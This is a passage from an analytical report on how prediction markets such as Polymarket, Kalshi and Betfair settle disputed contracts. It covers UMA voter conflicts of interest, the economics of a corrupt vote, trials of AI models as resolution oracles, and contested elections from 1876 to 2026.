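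On the same day, Polymarket posted a note saying that no source had confirmed a sale within the contract's timeframe and that later confirmation "does not qualify". By then, traders had challenged two proposals to resolve the contract as No, which sent it to a vote. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that Yes traded at 12 cents before the vote, even though the company had already said it made the sale. The traders who kept the price low were forecasting the voters' decision, much as traders in the 2006 missile contract had forecast the exchange's.

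The vote upheld No. Before it ended, a trader who posts as willo2 argued that UMA's voters had to honour the platform's own rules, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. An exchange needs some cutoff for evidence, because otherwise a No could never be final, but Polymarket stated this one only after the deadline, on the day the evidence appeared. The contract had not yet been settled, so counting the filing would not have delayed settlement.

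Polymarket's contracts on a sale by 30 June and by 31 December both paid Yes without a dispute. A researcher who used Polymarket's resolutions to date the sale would put it in June, but the company's filing shows it took place in May.

### When the exchange steps in

Polymarket cannot change the result of a UMA vote, but it can compensate traders who lost. In 2024 it listed a contract on whether Barron Trump, Donald Trump's youngest son, had been involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT. UMA's voters answered No. Polymarket publicly disagreed and said it would refund people who had bought Yes. DL News reported at the time that the company's reasons weren't immediately clear. It also quoted a critic who found it strange that speculation by people with no insight would produce a "true" answer about "largely private information". That criticism also applies to Polymarket's own ruling, since nobody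 outside the project could check the facts.

The same report describes an earlier dispute about the Titan submersible, which imploded on a trip to the ocean floor in 2023. After the US Coast Guard found pieces of it, UMA's voters decided that the Titan had been found, in a contract worth $2 million. Critics objected to that ruling too, but Polymarket had no general practice of correcting votes, so traders cannot count on a refund just because it once gave one.

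Kalshi, by contrast, can settle a market without ruling Yes or No. Polymarket ruled that Cardi B had performed at the Super Bowl, while Kalshi "essentially gave out refunds", according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). These were only approximate refunds, because Kalshi paid 26 cents per Yes contract regardless of the purchase price. Someone who had bought Yes at 60 cents lost 34 cents, and someone who had bought at 10 cents gained 16.

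When Ali Khamenei died, Kalshi settled its market on whether he would leave office at the last traded price. This avoided rewarding people for a killing, but traders who had correctly bet that he would leave did not receive the full dollar. A fallback of this kind still leads to fewer wrong resolutions than a forced vote.

### Voters who hold the bet

UMA's voters can bet on the contracts they judge. The *Wall Street Journal* compared blockchain records of votes and trades and linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). The *Journal* also found that in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. *Strange Judges*, a newsletter article on the same findings, reports more than 300 such disputes.

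Barron's (2026) got a much higher figure from a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA's voters had decided over four months. In 36 of them (72%), voters had active bets on the contract, and all of these voters voted in line with their bets. In a contract involving Trump and Xi Jinping, for example, two voters held positions that would pay on No, and both voted No. Chance alone can't explain the gap between 72% and 20%, because a sample of 50 puts the true share between about 58% and 83%. The two newspapers probably defined a stake differently or matched wallets to accounts by different methods, and Barron's used an AI coding tool to search the records. Both newspapers belong to Dow Jones, which has a commercial agreement with Polymarket, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

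The perfect match between bets and votes shows that a voter's bet and vote are not independent evidence, but it doesn't prove that the bets caused the votes. Someone who sincerely thinks a peace deal is permanent will probably both buy Yes and vote Yes. A better test would compare voters with and without bets on the same contract, or look at voters who bought shares only after the dispute began. Still, a court would remove a judge who had bet on a case, however sincere the judge was.

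A few wallets also hold most of the votes. The *Journal* found that the ten largest cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. According to Chepkova's *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* (2026), Bloomberg attributed more than half of the tokens used in dispute votes to nine wallets. *SoK* found in 2025 that five wallets had 45.6% of the votes and thirteen had more than 65%, which was enough to pass any answer. The Defiant put the top ten at about 30% of average turnout in summer 2025, but the later counts are all higher. One person can own several wallets, so the number of people who can decide a dispute may be even smaller.

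Polymarket argues that the risk of losing money keeps voters honest. It told Barron's that voters must stake tokens and that "incorrect votes are penalized through slashing", meaning the loss of part of the stake. But UMA slashes whoever votes against the winning answer, so if traders whose bet should have lost win the vote, those who voted for the correct answer lose part of their stake.

Some voters defend voting on contracts in which they hold positions. A prominent voter known as Scout, whom a voting group called UMA.rocks had removed over allegations of manipulation, told the *Journal* that he did so regularly and that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Someone with money in a contract does have a reason to read its rules closely, and UMA's small rewards give a disinterested voter little reason to spend an hour on them. But close reading also helps a voter find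 an argument for the side he has already bought. UMA could ask interested people to submit evidence and leave the votes to others, as courts do, although anonymous wallets would make such a rule hard to enforce.

Nic Carter, a venture investor, told the *Journal* that deciding disputes "should be Polymarket's responsibility". Under its terms of use, Polymarket "is not responsible for any disputes" about how contracts resolve. Chepkova gives a legal reason for the company's reluctance to decide them. Polymarket moved to UMA in 2022, and leaving disputes to outsiders supported its argument that the exchange was a decentralised system outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. Coplan has called the current process "messy" and said improvements are coming.

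Traders have started to test that disclaimer. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation. Liu and colleagues cite news reports that traders sued the company that month over the Strategy ruling, probably the same case. Users who lost on the Iran contract, including one who told Calcalist he had lost about $2,300, have also threatened to sue. The allegation is not a finding, but a lawsuit could force Polymarket to disclose messages and account records that outsiders can't get from the blockchain.

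### What a wrong vote is worth

Suppose an event has clearly not happened, but Yes shares trade at 5 cents because a few traders think the voters might wrongly answer Yes. Someone buys 1,000,000 shares for $50,000. The buyer loses that money if the voters answer No, but makes a profit of $950,000 if they answer Yes, because the shares then pay $1 million.

If the buyer also holds $2 million in UMA's tokens, he can vote for the wrong answer himself. Suppose a failed vote costs him 1% of his stake, or $20,000. He then risks $70,000 to gain $950,000, so the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 7% (70,000 ÷ 1,020,000). If it succeeds, he loses none of his stake and receives the usual voting reward.

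Buying a million shares at 5 cents is harder than it sounds, because somebody has to sell them and a large purchase pushes the price up. People who hold No also stand to lose a great deal, so they have reason to vote. The attack works best when a contract has plenty of money in it and voters aren't paying attention.

UMA relies partly on a fall in its token's price to punish a corrupt vote, but *SoK* points out that the lower price also makes it cheaper to buy enough tokens for the next attack.

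Liu and colleagues propose a stricter condition, under which voters who cause a wrong settlement must stand to lose at least as much as they could gain. If π is the most that anyone could gain from a wrong answer and α is the share of the votes needed to impose it, the total stake behind the contract must be at least π ÷ α. UMA requires 65% of the votes, so a possible gain of $1 million requires a total stake of about $1.54 million. Anyone who controls 65% of that stake has $1 million at risk and can't make a net profit.

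The same tokens can't back several contracts at full value. Suppose a voter has staked $1 million, and someone could gain $600,000 from a wrong answer on either of two disputed contracts, so each contract needs about $923,000 behind it. The stake covers either contract alone, but someone who corrupted both could gain $1.2 million and lose only $1 million, because the system can take each token only once. Liu and colleagues therefore add up each voter's share of the requirement across all contracts in a voting round, and postpone some contracts if the total is too high.

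The condition also requires somebody to confiscate the stake after a corrupt vote, and nobody does this at UMA. In the researchers' design, the exchange pays traders as soon as the vote is final but keeps the voters' tokens locked for a further period, such as 48 hours. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer doesn't reverse the payout but can confiscate the tokens of people who voted for a false answer and use them to compensate the traders who lost.

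The researchers tested the idea on 3,029 Polymarket contracts that traders had challenged before June 2026. They treated each contract's open interest, the value of the positions still open when the challenge was made, as the possible gain and compared it with the dollar value of UMA voters' stakes at that time. In 24 of the contracts, or 0.8%, the possible gain exceeded the stakes of all the voters combined. Open interest measures the danger better than trading volume, which also counts resold shares. Critics used volume after the suit dispute, when they compared $242 million in trades with the $95 million total market value of UMA's tokens. But open interest leaves out bets on related contracts and other exchanges, so the possible gain can be larger than it suggests.

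For the other contracts, the researchers simulated how much the system would have to pay to get enough voters to check the evidence. In 99% of the contracts, total rewards of about $20 were enough if checking cost a voter $0.20 on average with help from AI. The total rose to about $120 at an average of $1, for about five minutes of a person's time, and to about $480 at $4, for about twenty minutes. All three totals are below the $750 bond that a losing proposer or objector forfeits.

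These rewards are low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake a contract needs. The design would make those holders accountable, but they would still decide most disputes. Traders would ultimately have to trust the reviewer, whom the model assumes to be always right. The model also assumes that every disputed question has one correct answer that voters can look up. Liu and colleagues say this excludes contracts like the ones on Zelenskyy's suit and Strategy's sale. The design could have punished the minerals vote, but a reviewer could not fairly confiscate tokens over the meaning of "suit".

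### Replacing the voters with software

Some exchanges settle markets without a vote. Hyperliquid, a blockchain trading platform, opened outcome markets in May 2026 that settle when the computers running its blockchain read a data source named in advance. That works for a price or a score, but no data feed reports whether a peace deal is permanent. Several researchers have therefore tried AI language models for such questions, since these can search the news and read a contract's rules.

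In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta the same 1,189 Kalshi questions and the same news articles, up to ten per question. Each model answered Yes or No with a confidence score, and the system combined the answers in a weighted vote. The combined answers matched Kalshi's resolutions 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model and 59% for always answering No.

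| Subject | Questions | Matched Kalshi's resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | 30 | 93.3% |
| Sport | 269 | 92.9% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% |
| World events | 29 | 86.2% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% |
| Economics | 21 | 66.7% |
| Cryptocurrency | 59 | 66.1% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% |

The figures for subjects with only 20 or 30 questions are rough. The order of subjects broadly agrees with a 2025 study by Chainlink's research arm, which Kota describes. In that study, a single model answered 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket questions and was right 99.7% of the time on sport, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. These figures may be too high, because the study didn't exclude questions whose answers the model might have learned in training.

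Kota gives examples of how the models fail. In some cases the search missed the crucial article. For example, none of the ten sources on *Saturday Night Live* hosts mentioned Glen Powell, and all three models answered that he hadn't hosted. In another case, the articles on the S&P 500 contained only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of a report that the index had passed 6,699.99 as proof that it hadn't. One model took a question about whether the word "Star" appeared in Taylor Swift's lyrics as a question about a performer named Star.

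The models also tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, three models that are each right 82% of the time would reach about 91% by majority vote, but these three reached only 82.9%. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was wrong too in 77% of cases. On one question about Medicaid cuts, all three models found the right figures but wrongly answered No because no article said the bill had become law.

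Adding a round of debate between the models didn't help, and accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota attributes this to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. That happened, but it can't explain much of the fall. Models changed a right answer to a wrong one 45 times and a wrong answer to a right one 43 times, so most of the gap must have come from differences in the first round of answers.

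When all three models agreed with high confidence, as they did on 563 questions, they matched Kalshi's resolution 97.9% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Kota therefore suggests settling the confident, unanimous questions automatically and sending the rest, about half, to people. Twelve of the 563 would still have been wrong, so traders would need a way to dispute automatic settlements. The models available by late 2026 were stronger and would probably make fewer mistakes with dates and rules.

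UMA has its own bot, which costs about half a cent per question and can answer "too early" when there is little evidence. Kota puts its accuracy at about 78% overall in one passage and about 90% in another. The bot also compares its answers with live Polymarket prices. This is a sensible way to catch blunders, but in a contested market the price partly reflects how traders expect UMA's voters to vote, and someone can move it by spending money.

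Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on a harder set of contracts, 259 from Polymarket that traders had disputed and that had since resolved. They told the models to search only for information published before the decision. The best model, from DeepSeek, matched the final result in 232 cases, or 89.6%. An older OpenAI model with web search matched 71.4%.

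These results are weaker evidence about whether models could replace UMA's voters than they seem. In the researchers' typical case, a contract draws one objection, receives a new proposal and then resolves. Under Polymarket's procedure, such a contract resolves according to the second proposal, without a token vote, so many of the 259 were probably simple cases of someone proposing too soon. The researchers also relied on an instruction to keep the models from reading later news, which might have included the result. And the score measures agreement with how the contract resolved, so a model that answered correctly where the voters had been wrong would lose a point.

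The same models were poor at predicting which contracts traders would dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time on 1,098 rule texts, half of them from disputed contracts, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from conflicting or late news, not from the wording. This is compatible with the link Mahrous and Di Pietro found between difficult wording and disputes, because difficult wording can make disputes more likely and still be too weak a factor to predict individual cases.

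A model given the news in late March 2025 would very likely have produced the answer that Ukraine had not yet agreed to a minerals deal, and it would have had no financial stake in the outcome. On 31 May 2026 the same model would have found no evidence that Strategy had sold any bitcoin, because nobody had published any. On 1 June it would have found the filing, and its answer would have depended on whether it had been instructed to count late evidence.

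## How contested elections were resolved, from 1876 to 2026

Contested elections tie up more money than most disputes, the losing side often goes to court, and the officials whose declarations settle the bets under the rules may themselves be involved in the dispute. Exchanges and bookmakers have handled these elections very differently over 150 years. A New York pool-seller refunded the bets. In 2020 some firms paid within days, while Betfair waited five weeks. Polymarket once paid out on a candidate whom the electoral authority had declared the loser.

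### 1876: the bets called off

*Historical Presidential Betting Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2004) describes large and often well-organised markets for betting on US presidential elections from 1868 to 1940. In the 1870s, much of the New York betting went through pools. A pool-seller auctioned the candidates one at a time, held all the money, and paid it, less a commission, to whoever had bought the winner. The leading seller was John Morrissey, a former boxing champion and Democratic politician.

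Suppose one bidder paid $100 for the Democrat, Samuel Tilden, and another paid $80 for the Republican, Rutherford Hayes. The seller would hold $180 and, after taking a 3% commission, owe $174.60 to the bidder who had backed the next president.

On election night in 1876, Samuel Tilden appeared to have beaten Rutherford Hayes. By midnight he led by about 225,000 votes out of more than 8.2 million, according to Dickinson College. But he had 184 electoral votes and needed 185. Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina each sent Congress rival sets of returns, and the parties also disputed one elector in Oregon. Congress created a fifteen-member commission, which voted eight to seven to give Hayes all twenty disputed votes. Congress declared Hayes elected on 2 March 1877, two days before the new term began.

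By the usual account, Morrissey cancelled his pools and returned the stakes, minus his commission. In the example, the Tilden buyer would get back $97 and the Hayes buyer $77.60. Many bettors objected, and in 1877 the New York legislature outlawed pool-selling.

Both sides had a case for collecting. Tilden's backers had bet on the candidate with the most votes, and Hayes's had bet at long odds on the man who became president. Morrissey kept his commission either way, so refunding the bets cost him nothing and spared him from choosing a winner that half his customers would reject. A cancelled pool is evidence only that the result was in serious doubt, as it was in 1876, so nobody can cite it as proof that Tilden or Hayes won.

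### 2000: right about a different question

The Iowa Electronic Markets avoided Morrissey's problem by settling contracts on the popular vote rather than on who became president. According to the *IEM Prospectus* for the 2000 winner-takes-all market, each contract paid $1 if the party's nominee received the most popular votes among the Democratic, Republican and Reform candidates, and nothing otherwise. Salon (2000) reports that the market used the popular vote as published in the *New York Times* on the morning of 10 November, three days after the election.

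On 10 November 2000, nobody knew who had won the presidency because Florida was still recounting its votes. The Supreme Court stopped the recount on 12 December, which left George W. Bush with a majority in the Electoral College. Al Gore had won the national popular vote by about half a percentage point, so the Iowa Electronic Markets correctly followed its rule of settling on the popular vote and paid holders of the Democratic contract.

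Traders had expected the opposite. Gore's contracts were trading at about 25 cents on the last day, according to the Daily Bruin (2004). Two professors bought some as part of an experiment, and each $100 they spent at that price returned $400. The Bush contracts paid nothing, but someone who had read their price as a roughly 75% chance that Bush would become president would have thought the forecast was good.

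Salon judged that both of Iowa's presidential markets had failed that year, the winner-takes-all market and the vote-share market, which paid $1 multiplied by the candidate's share of the popular vote. In Salon's example, someone who bought Bush at 40 cents made 8 cents a contract when he won 48%. "Failed" is too harsh for the payouts, because the rules were clear in advance and Iowa applied them. The vote-share design also works well when the count is close. Gore and Bush finished about half a percentage point apart, so their payouts differed by about half a cent. A mistake of a few thousand votes would hardly have changed what anyone received in that market, but it could have changed the payout on a winner-takes-all contract by a whole dollar.

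Iowa's rule settled the market too early, because it relied on one newspaper on one morning, while states were still counting absentee ballots. Gore's national lead held, but if it had reversed, the market would already have paid out on the wrong result.

The Iowa markets continued to settle on the popular vote, so in 2016 they paid on Hillary Clinton. Thomas Gruca, of the Iowa markets, told The Gazette that traders had too little information to support a viable market on the Electoral College. Before the 2024 election, Iowa's contract on the Democrats winning the popular vote stood at 87 cents, which was easy to misquote as Kamala Harris's chance of becoming president. Donald Trump won both the popular vote and the presidency.

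### 2020: five weeks between payouts

In 2020 Joe Biden won both the popular and the electoral vote, and American news organisations called the race for him on 7 November, four days after polls closed. Donald Trump refused to accept the result, disputed it in several states and sued.

Most British and Irish bookmakers paid out based on the media's call. Racing Post's *US presidential election 2020* lists Betfred, William Hill and BoyleSports among the first to pay. Bet365 followed. Ladbrokes and Coral had held back because of the lawsuits but said they would pay on the Monday, while Betway still hadn't settled. Betfair's two rival exchanges, Smarkets and Betdaq, also paid.

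Betfair delayed paying out on the 2020 presidential election. The Independent's *Bookies hold back Biden payouts* reported that almost $600 million was waiting on its exchange, compared with $258 million in 2016. The company said it would pay only when there was "certainty around which candidate has the most projected Electoral College votes". In late November, it said it expected to wait until the electors voted on 14 December, citing recounts, possible legal challenges and advice from American lawyers.

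Betfair's rules supported its critics. *Betfair responds to critics over its delay in settling Wh2020 bets* (2020) compared Betfair's statement with its terms, under which the market would settle on the candidate with the most *projected* electoral votes. The post appeared on PoliticalBetting, a site founded by Mike Smithson, who had objected to Betfair's handling of the 2006 Senate contract. News organisations issue projections before officials finalise the results, and all the major ones had done so by 7 November. Betfair had added a requirement of "certainty" about the projection, much as Tradesports had added a requirement of "direct" confirmation to its missile contract.

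Betfair could answer that it was holding its customers' money. A bookmaker who pays out too early on the wrong candidate loses his own money and can treat the loss as a publicity expense. An exchange pays winners with the losers' stakes, so if it pays the wrong side, it must either recover the money from thousands of customers or pay the right side from its own funds. But Smarkets and Betdaq were also exchanges, and they took the risk of paying early.

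The other criticism was that Betfair stood to profit from the delay. According to *And Betfair hasn't even settled the £40m popular vote market* (2020), by 5 December customers had matched about £1 billion in further bets since the networks' call, on which the company would earn commission. Betfair had also not settled its market on the popular vote, where customers had matched more than £40 million. That market's rule named CNN's published figures, which showed Biden more than seven million votes ahead, a margin that lawsuits over a few states could not plausibly overturn. The commission doesn't prove a motive for delaying the main market, where legal advice at least gave Betfair a reason to wait, but that reason barely applied to the popular vote.

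Betfair began paying on 14 December, after the electors had given Biden 306 votes and Trump 232. BetOnline, an offshore sportsbook that had also announced it would wait for the electors, paid the next day. PredictIt's spokeswoman had said in November that it would not pay until all the electoral counts were in. It also paid on the presidency, but left its contracts on turnout and the margin of victory open until the Federal Election Commission's final tally, due months later.

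People who had bet on Trump complained when firms paid out on Biden. In November 2020, dozens of them protested on Twitter that Bet365 had settled while Trump was demanding recounts. Bet365 replied that Biden had enough votes "to be deemed the winner", according to Mediaite. A month later, Business Insider reported that European customers who had bet thousands on Trump were planning legal action against Betfair over its settlement. Betfair answered that its rule was based on projected electoral votes and that the candidate with the most was "clearly Joe Biden".

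The contract's wording supports Betfair's reply. It never required anyone to take office, so Trump backers hoping for a reversal in January were relying on a condition it didn't contain. But Betfair weakened its position by waiting to settle. It had told customers that recounts and lawsuits mattered, so those who still believed in the lawsuits could ask why they stopped mattering on 14 December.

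The delay also gave people five more weeks to bet and lose money. A decision published by the Northern Territory Government in Australia describes a customer who deposited about $92,000 on 25 October and $200,000 on 30 October, and made his last deposit on 14 December. When Betfair settled on 15 December, Australian time, he lost all his wagers, about $693,000. He withdrew the remaining $4,000. He complained to the regulator that Betfair had misled him about when it would settle and so deprived him of the chance to cash out. After early November, traders on Smarkets or Betdaq could neither cash out nor add to their bets.

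### Venezuela, 2024: the declared winner loses

In the American cases, the official result, when it came, agreed with the best evidence. In Venezuela, the official result contradicted the best evidence, and the contract's rules allowed it to be settled on the basis of either.

Venezuela held a presidential election on 28 July 2024, in which Nicolás Maduro sought re-election against the main opposition candidate, Edmundo González. Polymarket's contract on Maduro would resolve Yes if he "wins". Its primary source was official information from Venezuela, but under its rules "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". If nobody knew the result by the end of 2024, the contract would resolve No.

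The National Electoral Council, which Maduro's government controlled, announced that he had won with 51.2% of the vote but did not publish results by polling station. The opposition had collected copies of the tally sheets that voting machines print when the polls close, and it put them online. The sheets covered more than four-fifths of the machines and showed González with about two-thirds of the vote.

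Before the count, traders put Maduro's chances at 75–80%, although exit polls showed him losing, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*. After the council's announcement, his odds rose to 95%. Polymarket then posted, while its market favored Maduro, that Venezuelans had used it as "a source of accurate, real-time truth" about who would win.

Someone proposed Maduro as the outcome, and others objected. When CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language cryptocurrency site, reported on the argument, people had bet more than $3.5 million and Maduro stood at 85%. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recorded him at 75% on 2 August and 57% on 5 August. The contract resolved to González on 6 August, with $6.15 million bet. If the two totals are comparable, roughly two-fifths of the money was bet after the polls had closed, on how UMA's voters would read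 the rule.

#### The case for Maduro

A rule that calls one source "primary" normally means that people should look there first and go elsewhere only if they find nothing. The electoral council, which declares Venezuelan results, had declared one. If newspapers can overrule the primary source whenever they distrust it, calling it "primary" has no effect.

Traders had also relied on that reading. Exit polls showed Maduro losing, so his price of 75–80% makes much more sense as a forecast of what the council would announce than as a forecast of the ballots. His control of the council was well known, and traders who bought Maduro for that reason predicted the announcement correctly but lost their money.

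A third argument is that there was no "consensus" in early August that González had won. Many news organisations reported that the opposition's tallies were credible and the council's figures were not, but that is a weaker claim than saying he had won. The United States recognised him as the winner on 1 August, while Russia and China congratulated Maduro, and Brazil, Colombia and Mexico asked the council to publish its detailed results. UMA's voters could have answered "too early", since almost five months remained before the deadline.

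#### The case for González

Polymarket's contract was on who won the election, and an official declaration is only evidence of that. According to the LessWrong post, the play-money site Manifold tied its contract to whoever the electoral council declared the winner, which plainly pointed to Maduro. Metaculus, a forecasting site, tied its question to the council's official results. Polymarket's text did neither, so a trader who bought González could fairly argue that the council's declaration was not meant to be decisive.

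Read literally, the phrase "will also suffice" allows either officials or reporting to establish the answer, and doesn't limit reporting to cases where officials are silent. Like Polymarket's rule for the 2025 inauguration, it doesn't cover a conflict between the two.

The tally sheets also make it harder to separate official from unofficial sources. The council's own machines printed them, and party witnesses kept copies. They are arguably official information from Venezuela, and better information than an announced percentage that nobody could check against any polling station. On this view, the conflict was between a politically controlled council's announcement and its own records, rather than between official and unofficial sources.

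Waiting until December would probably not have helped voters much either. Venezuela's supreme court endorsed Maduro later in August, but the council never released the detailed count, and foreign governments remained divided.

#### What the resolution is worth

The ballot evidence is much stronger for González than for Maduro, and the resolution matches what most outside observers concluded. The reading of the contract is a close question, because the word "primary" favours Maduro and the word "suffice" favours González. The price was 57% on the day before the decision, which suggests that traders who had argued about it for a week couldn't tell which reading would prevail. CriptoNoticias noted that González's backers were paid even though officials had not released the full results.

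UMA's voters had no information that readers of the published tally sheets lacked, so the resolution is not additional evidence of fraud. It also does not show who governed. Maduro took the oath in January 2025 and held power until American forces seized him a year later. A contract that settled on who took the oath, like Kalshi's on the US presidency, would have paid traders who bet on him.

Overlap's *Polymarket & The Venezuela Election* called the case another example of dispute resolution gone wrong. Overlap was building a competing oracle, so it had an interest in saying so, but its complaint doesn't depend on González having lost. Careful people could read the rule in opposite ways, so one side of the market would have been angry whichever way the vote went.

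### Romania, 2024: an election that ceased to exist

Contracts on Romania's 2024 presidential election had to be resolved after the election was annulled, which is rarer than a wrong result. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist little known weeks earlier, came first in the opening round on 24 November. He was due to face Elena Lasconi in a runoff on 8 December.

International IDEA's *Romania* (2024) reports that the Constitutional Court confirmed the first round on 2 December, after a recount, and annulled it four days later, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff. The court cited breaches of campaign finance rules and unequal opportunities for the candidates. *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, a paper from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, reports that the judges were unanimous and ordered the whole election to be rerun.

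A contract on the first-round winner that paid on the court's confirmation would have paid out on Georgescu, and the court withdrew the result within the week. Official certification is usually the safest trigger for payment, but it failed here because the certifying body reversed its decision.

The larger problem was the contract on who would win Romania's presidency in 2024, because nobody won. Polymarket paid holders of the "another candidate" contract, which resolved Yes after $12.3 million in trading. One account made $343,000 on it, according to PolyCoach's *Will another candidate win the 2024 Romanian Presidential election?*, a page that tracks traders' profits. Accrue's *Will Elena Lasconi win the 2024 Romanian Presidential election?* shows that Lasconi's contract resolved No.

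A smaller contract includes the reasoning in its rule. According to Struct's copy, the contract pays Yes if anyone other than Georgescu or Lasconi wins the runoff, "if there is no runoff", or if the runoff's results are not known by the end of July 2025. Polymarket must have written this version after the annulment, because it mentions the annulment.

The market on Romania's 2024 election resolved to "another candidate" after the annulment, although no other candidate had won. The rule was clear, but it used that label for every outcome except a win by one of the two finalists, including no election at all. After the first round, a contract on "another candidate" should have been nearly worthless because only Georgescu and Lasconi were in the runoff, but the annulment made it worth a dollar.

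Lasconi's buyers had the clearest grievance. One account in Accrue's copy had paid an average of 56 cents for Yes shares, so it lost $56 on every 100 shares because of a court's ruling on an election that Lasconi might have won. Morrissey would have returned the $56 less his commission, and Polymarket's 50–50 outcome would have paid $50. But splitting the money would have taken some of it from holders of No shares, whose contract literally paid if Lasconi did not win in 2024, and she didn't.

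The payment date is uncertain. PolyCoach gives 8 December, the day the runoff was due to take place. But it also lists the two biggest winners as holding their positions for about 150 days, and since the contract opened on 8 November, that would run to April 2025. They may have been slow to collect, but more likely 8 December is only the scheduled end date.

Polymarket wrote a more careful rule for its second contract on the Romanian presidency, which it opened after the government approved a new vote for May 2025. The rule, as given in Accrue's *Romania Presidential Election Winner*, covered any election that produced the next president. Nicușor Dan beat George Simion in the runoff on 18 May. By then traders treated the court as a separate risk. Struct lists a contract on whether the judges would also annul the May result, which drew $780,000 in trading and could stay open past its August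 deadline if a ruling was pending. The court rejected Simion's challenge, and Dan took office.

### Israel, October 2026: nobody to pay on

Israel voted on 27 October 2026, and by the end of that week the two big exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, were showing very different prices for its next prime minister. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, which wrote that traders on both exchanges appeared to have got the race wrong and that "three days after the polls closed, they still can't agree". The disagreement was over the price of a question that nobody could yet answer, not over who had won.

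On the day of Israel's election, Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief who leads the Yashar party, had a 44% chance of becoming prime minister on Kalshi and 55% on Polymarket (Petrov, 2026, *Israel Election Odds Split on Vote Day*). Exit polls then turned both markets against him. Polymarket's traders moved to the incumbent, Benjamin Netanyahu, with more than $70 million traded (i24NEWS, 2026, *Turnaround at PolyMarket after the exit polls*), and Eisenkot fell to 13% on Kalshi (Petrov, 2026, *Traders See Israel Deadlock, Not a New PM*). The final count left both blocs short of a majority, and by 30 October he was back at 25% on Kalshi (Mann, 2026, *Ex-Army Chief's Israel PM Odds Jump to 25%*). On 1 November he was ahead again on Polymarket, at about 47% to Netanyahu's 35%, according to Israelinfo's Russian-language report *Polymarket*.

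If the contracts were identical, the polling-day gap offered a nearly risk-free profit. A trader could have bought Eisenkot Yes on Kalshi for 44 cents and No on Polymarket for about 45, and collected $1 whatever happened. The 89 cents might have been tied up for eight months while the parties negotiated, but at 4% a year the lost interest would have been less than 2.5 cents. The 11-cent gap is also far larger than the usual 2–4% difference that Gebele and Matthes found between matching contracts.

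Different rules are the likely explanation. Solflare's *Who will succeed Netanyahu as Prime Minister of Israel?* reproduces a Kalshi contract that pays on the first new person to hold the office before 2045, including an interim prime minister. Netanyahu can't be the winning answer to that contract, but on Polymarket he could count as the next prime minister by forming another government.

But that difference should mostly have made Eisenkot's price higher on Kalshi. If Netanyahu formed the next government, Eisenkot's contract on Polymarket would lose, while Kalshi's succession contract would stay open and he could still win it years later. The chance that someone else would serve as a stopgap first should have lowered his Kalshi price by only a few cents. If news reports were quoting the succession contract, its wording doesn't explain why Kalshi's price was lower. More likely, two largely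 separate groups of traders were guessing about coalition talks, and few of them had money on both exchanges to close the gap.

The *Journal* had concluded too early that traders were wrong. Israeli voters elect the 120-member Knesset, and the president then asks one member to try to form a government. Netanyahu's party, Likud, had won 27 seats and Eisenkot's party, Yashar, had won 21. On 7 November Azulay (2026) reported in *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government* that 67 members had recommended Eisenkot, who had 28 days from the following day to form a government. By 23 November Eisenkot was at 60% on Polymarket and Netanyahu at 27%, with more than $93.5 million traded in total, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gadi Eisenkot leads Benjamin Netanyahu 60% to 27% in Polymarket betting*.

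None of this resolved either contract. Kalshi's succession contract resolves only when someone assumes the office; being elected or nominated is not enough. Eisenkot had planned to tell the president on 6 December, as his 28-day mandate ran out, that he had succeeded in forming a government. Israel National News' *Eisenkot weighs mandate extension as haredi talks remain unresolved* (2026) reports that he was instead considering asking for more time, because he had not reached a deal with an ultra-Orthodox party on exempting religious students from military service, and some members of his own party opposed the concessions. Israel had no new government that day, and Netanyahu remained in office as caretaker.

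Traders might have to wait through another election. Polymarket had a separate contract on that possibility, with one of the better rules in this history. According to The Jerusalem Post, it pays only if the Knesset formally dissolves or a legally binding decision sets a new national vote. Failed talks, threats and repeat votes at single polling stations don't count.

The prices on these side questions are less trustworthy than the rule. On 23 November traders gave a 48% chance that an early election would be called by the end of March 2027, and a 77% chance that a government would form by the end of June. Those add up to 125%, so the prices imply at least a 25% chance of both. That could happen if a coalition formed in December and collapsed within weeks, but 25% seems high. The December option in the early-election market had attracted only $4,141 in trading, and prices can be inconsistent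 when so little is traded.

### The six contests compared

| Election | Type of contest | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1876 | Rival returns from three states and a disputed elector in a fourth | Pool goes to the backer of the next president | Morrissey refunded stakes, less commission; Hayes took office |
| United States, 2000 | Popular and electoral votes pointed to different candidates | Most popular votes, as reported on 10 November (Iowa) | Paid on Gore; Bush took office |
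| United States, 2020 | Losing candidate refused to concede and sued | Most projected electoral votes (Betfair) | Smarkets and Betdaq paid on Biden after the media's call, Betfair on 14 December |
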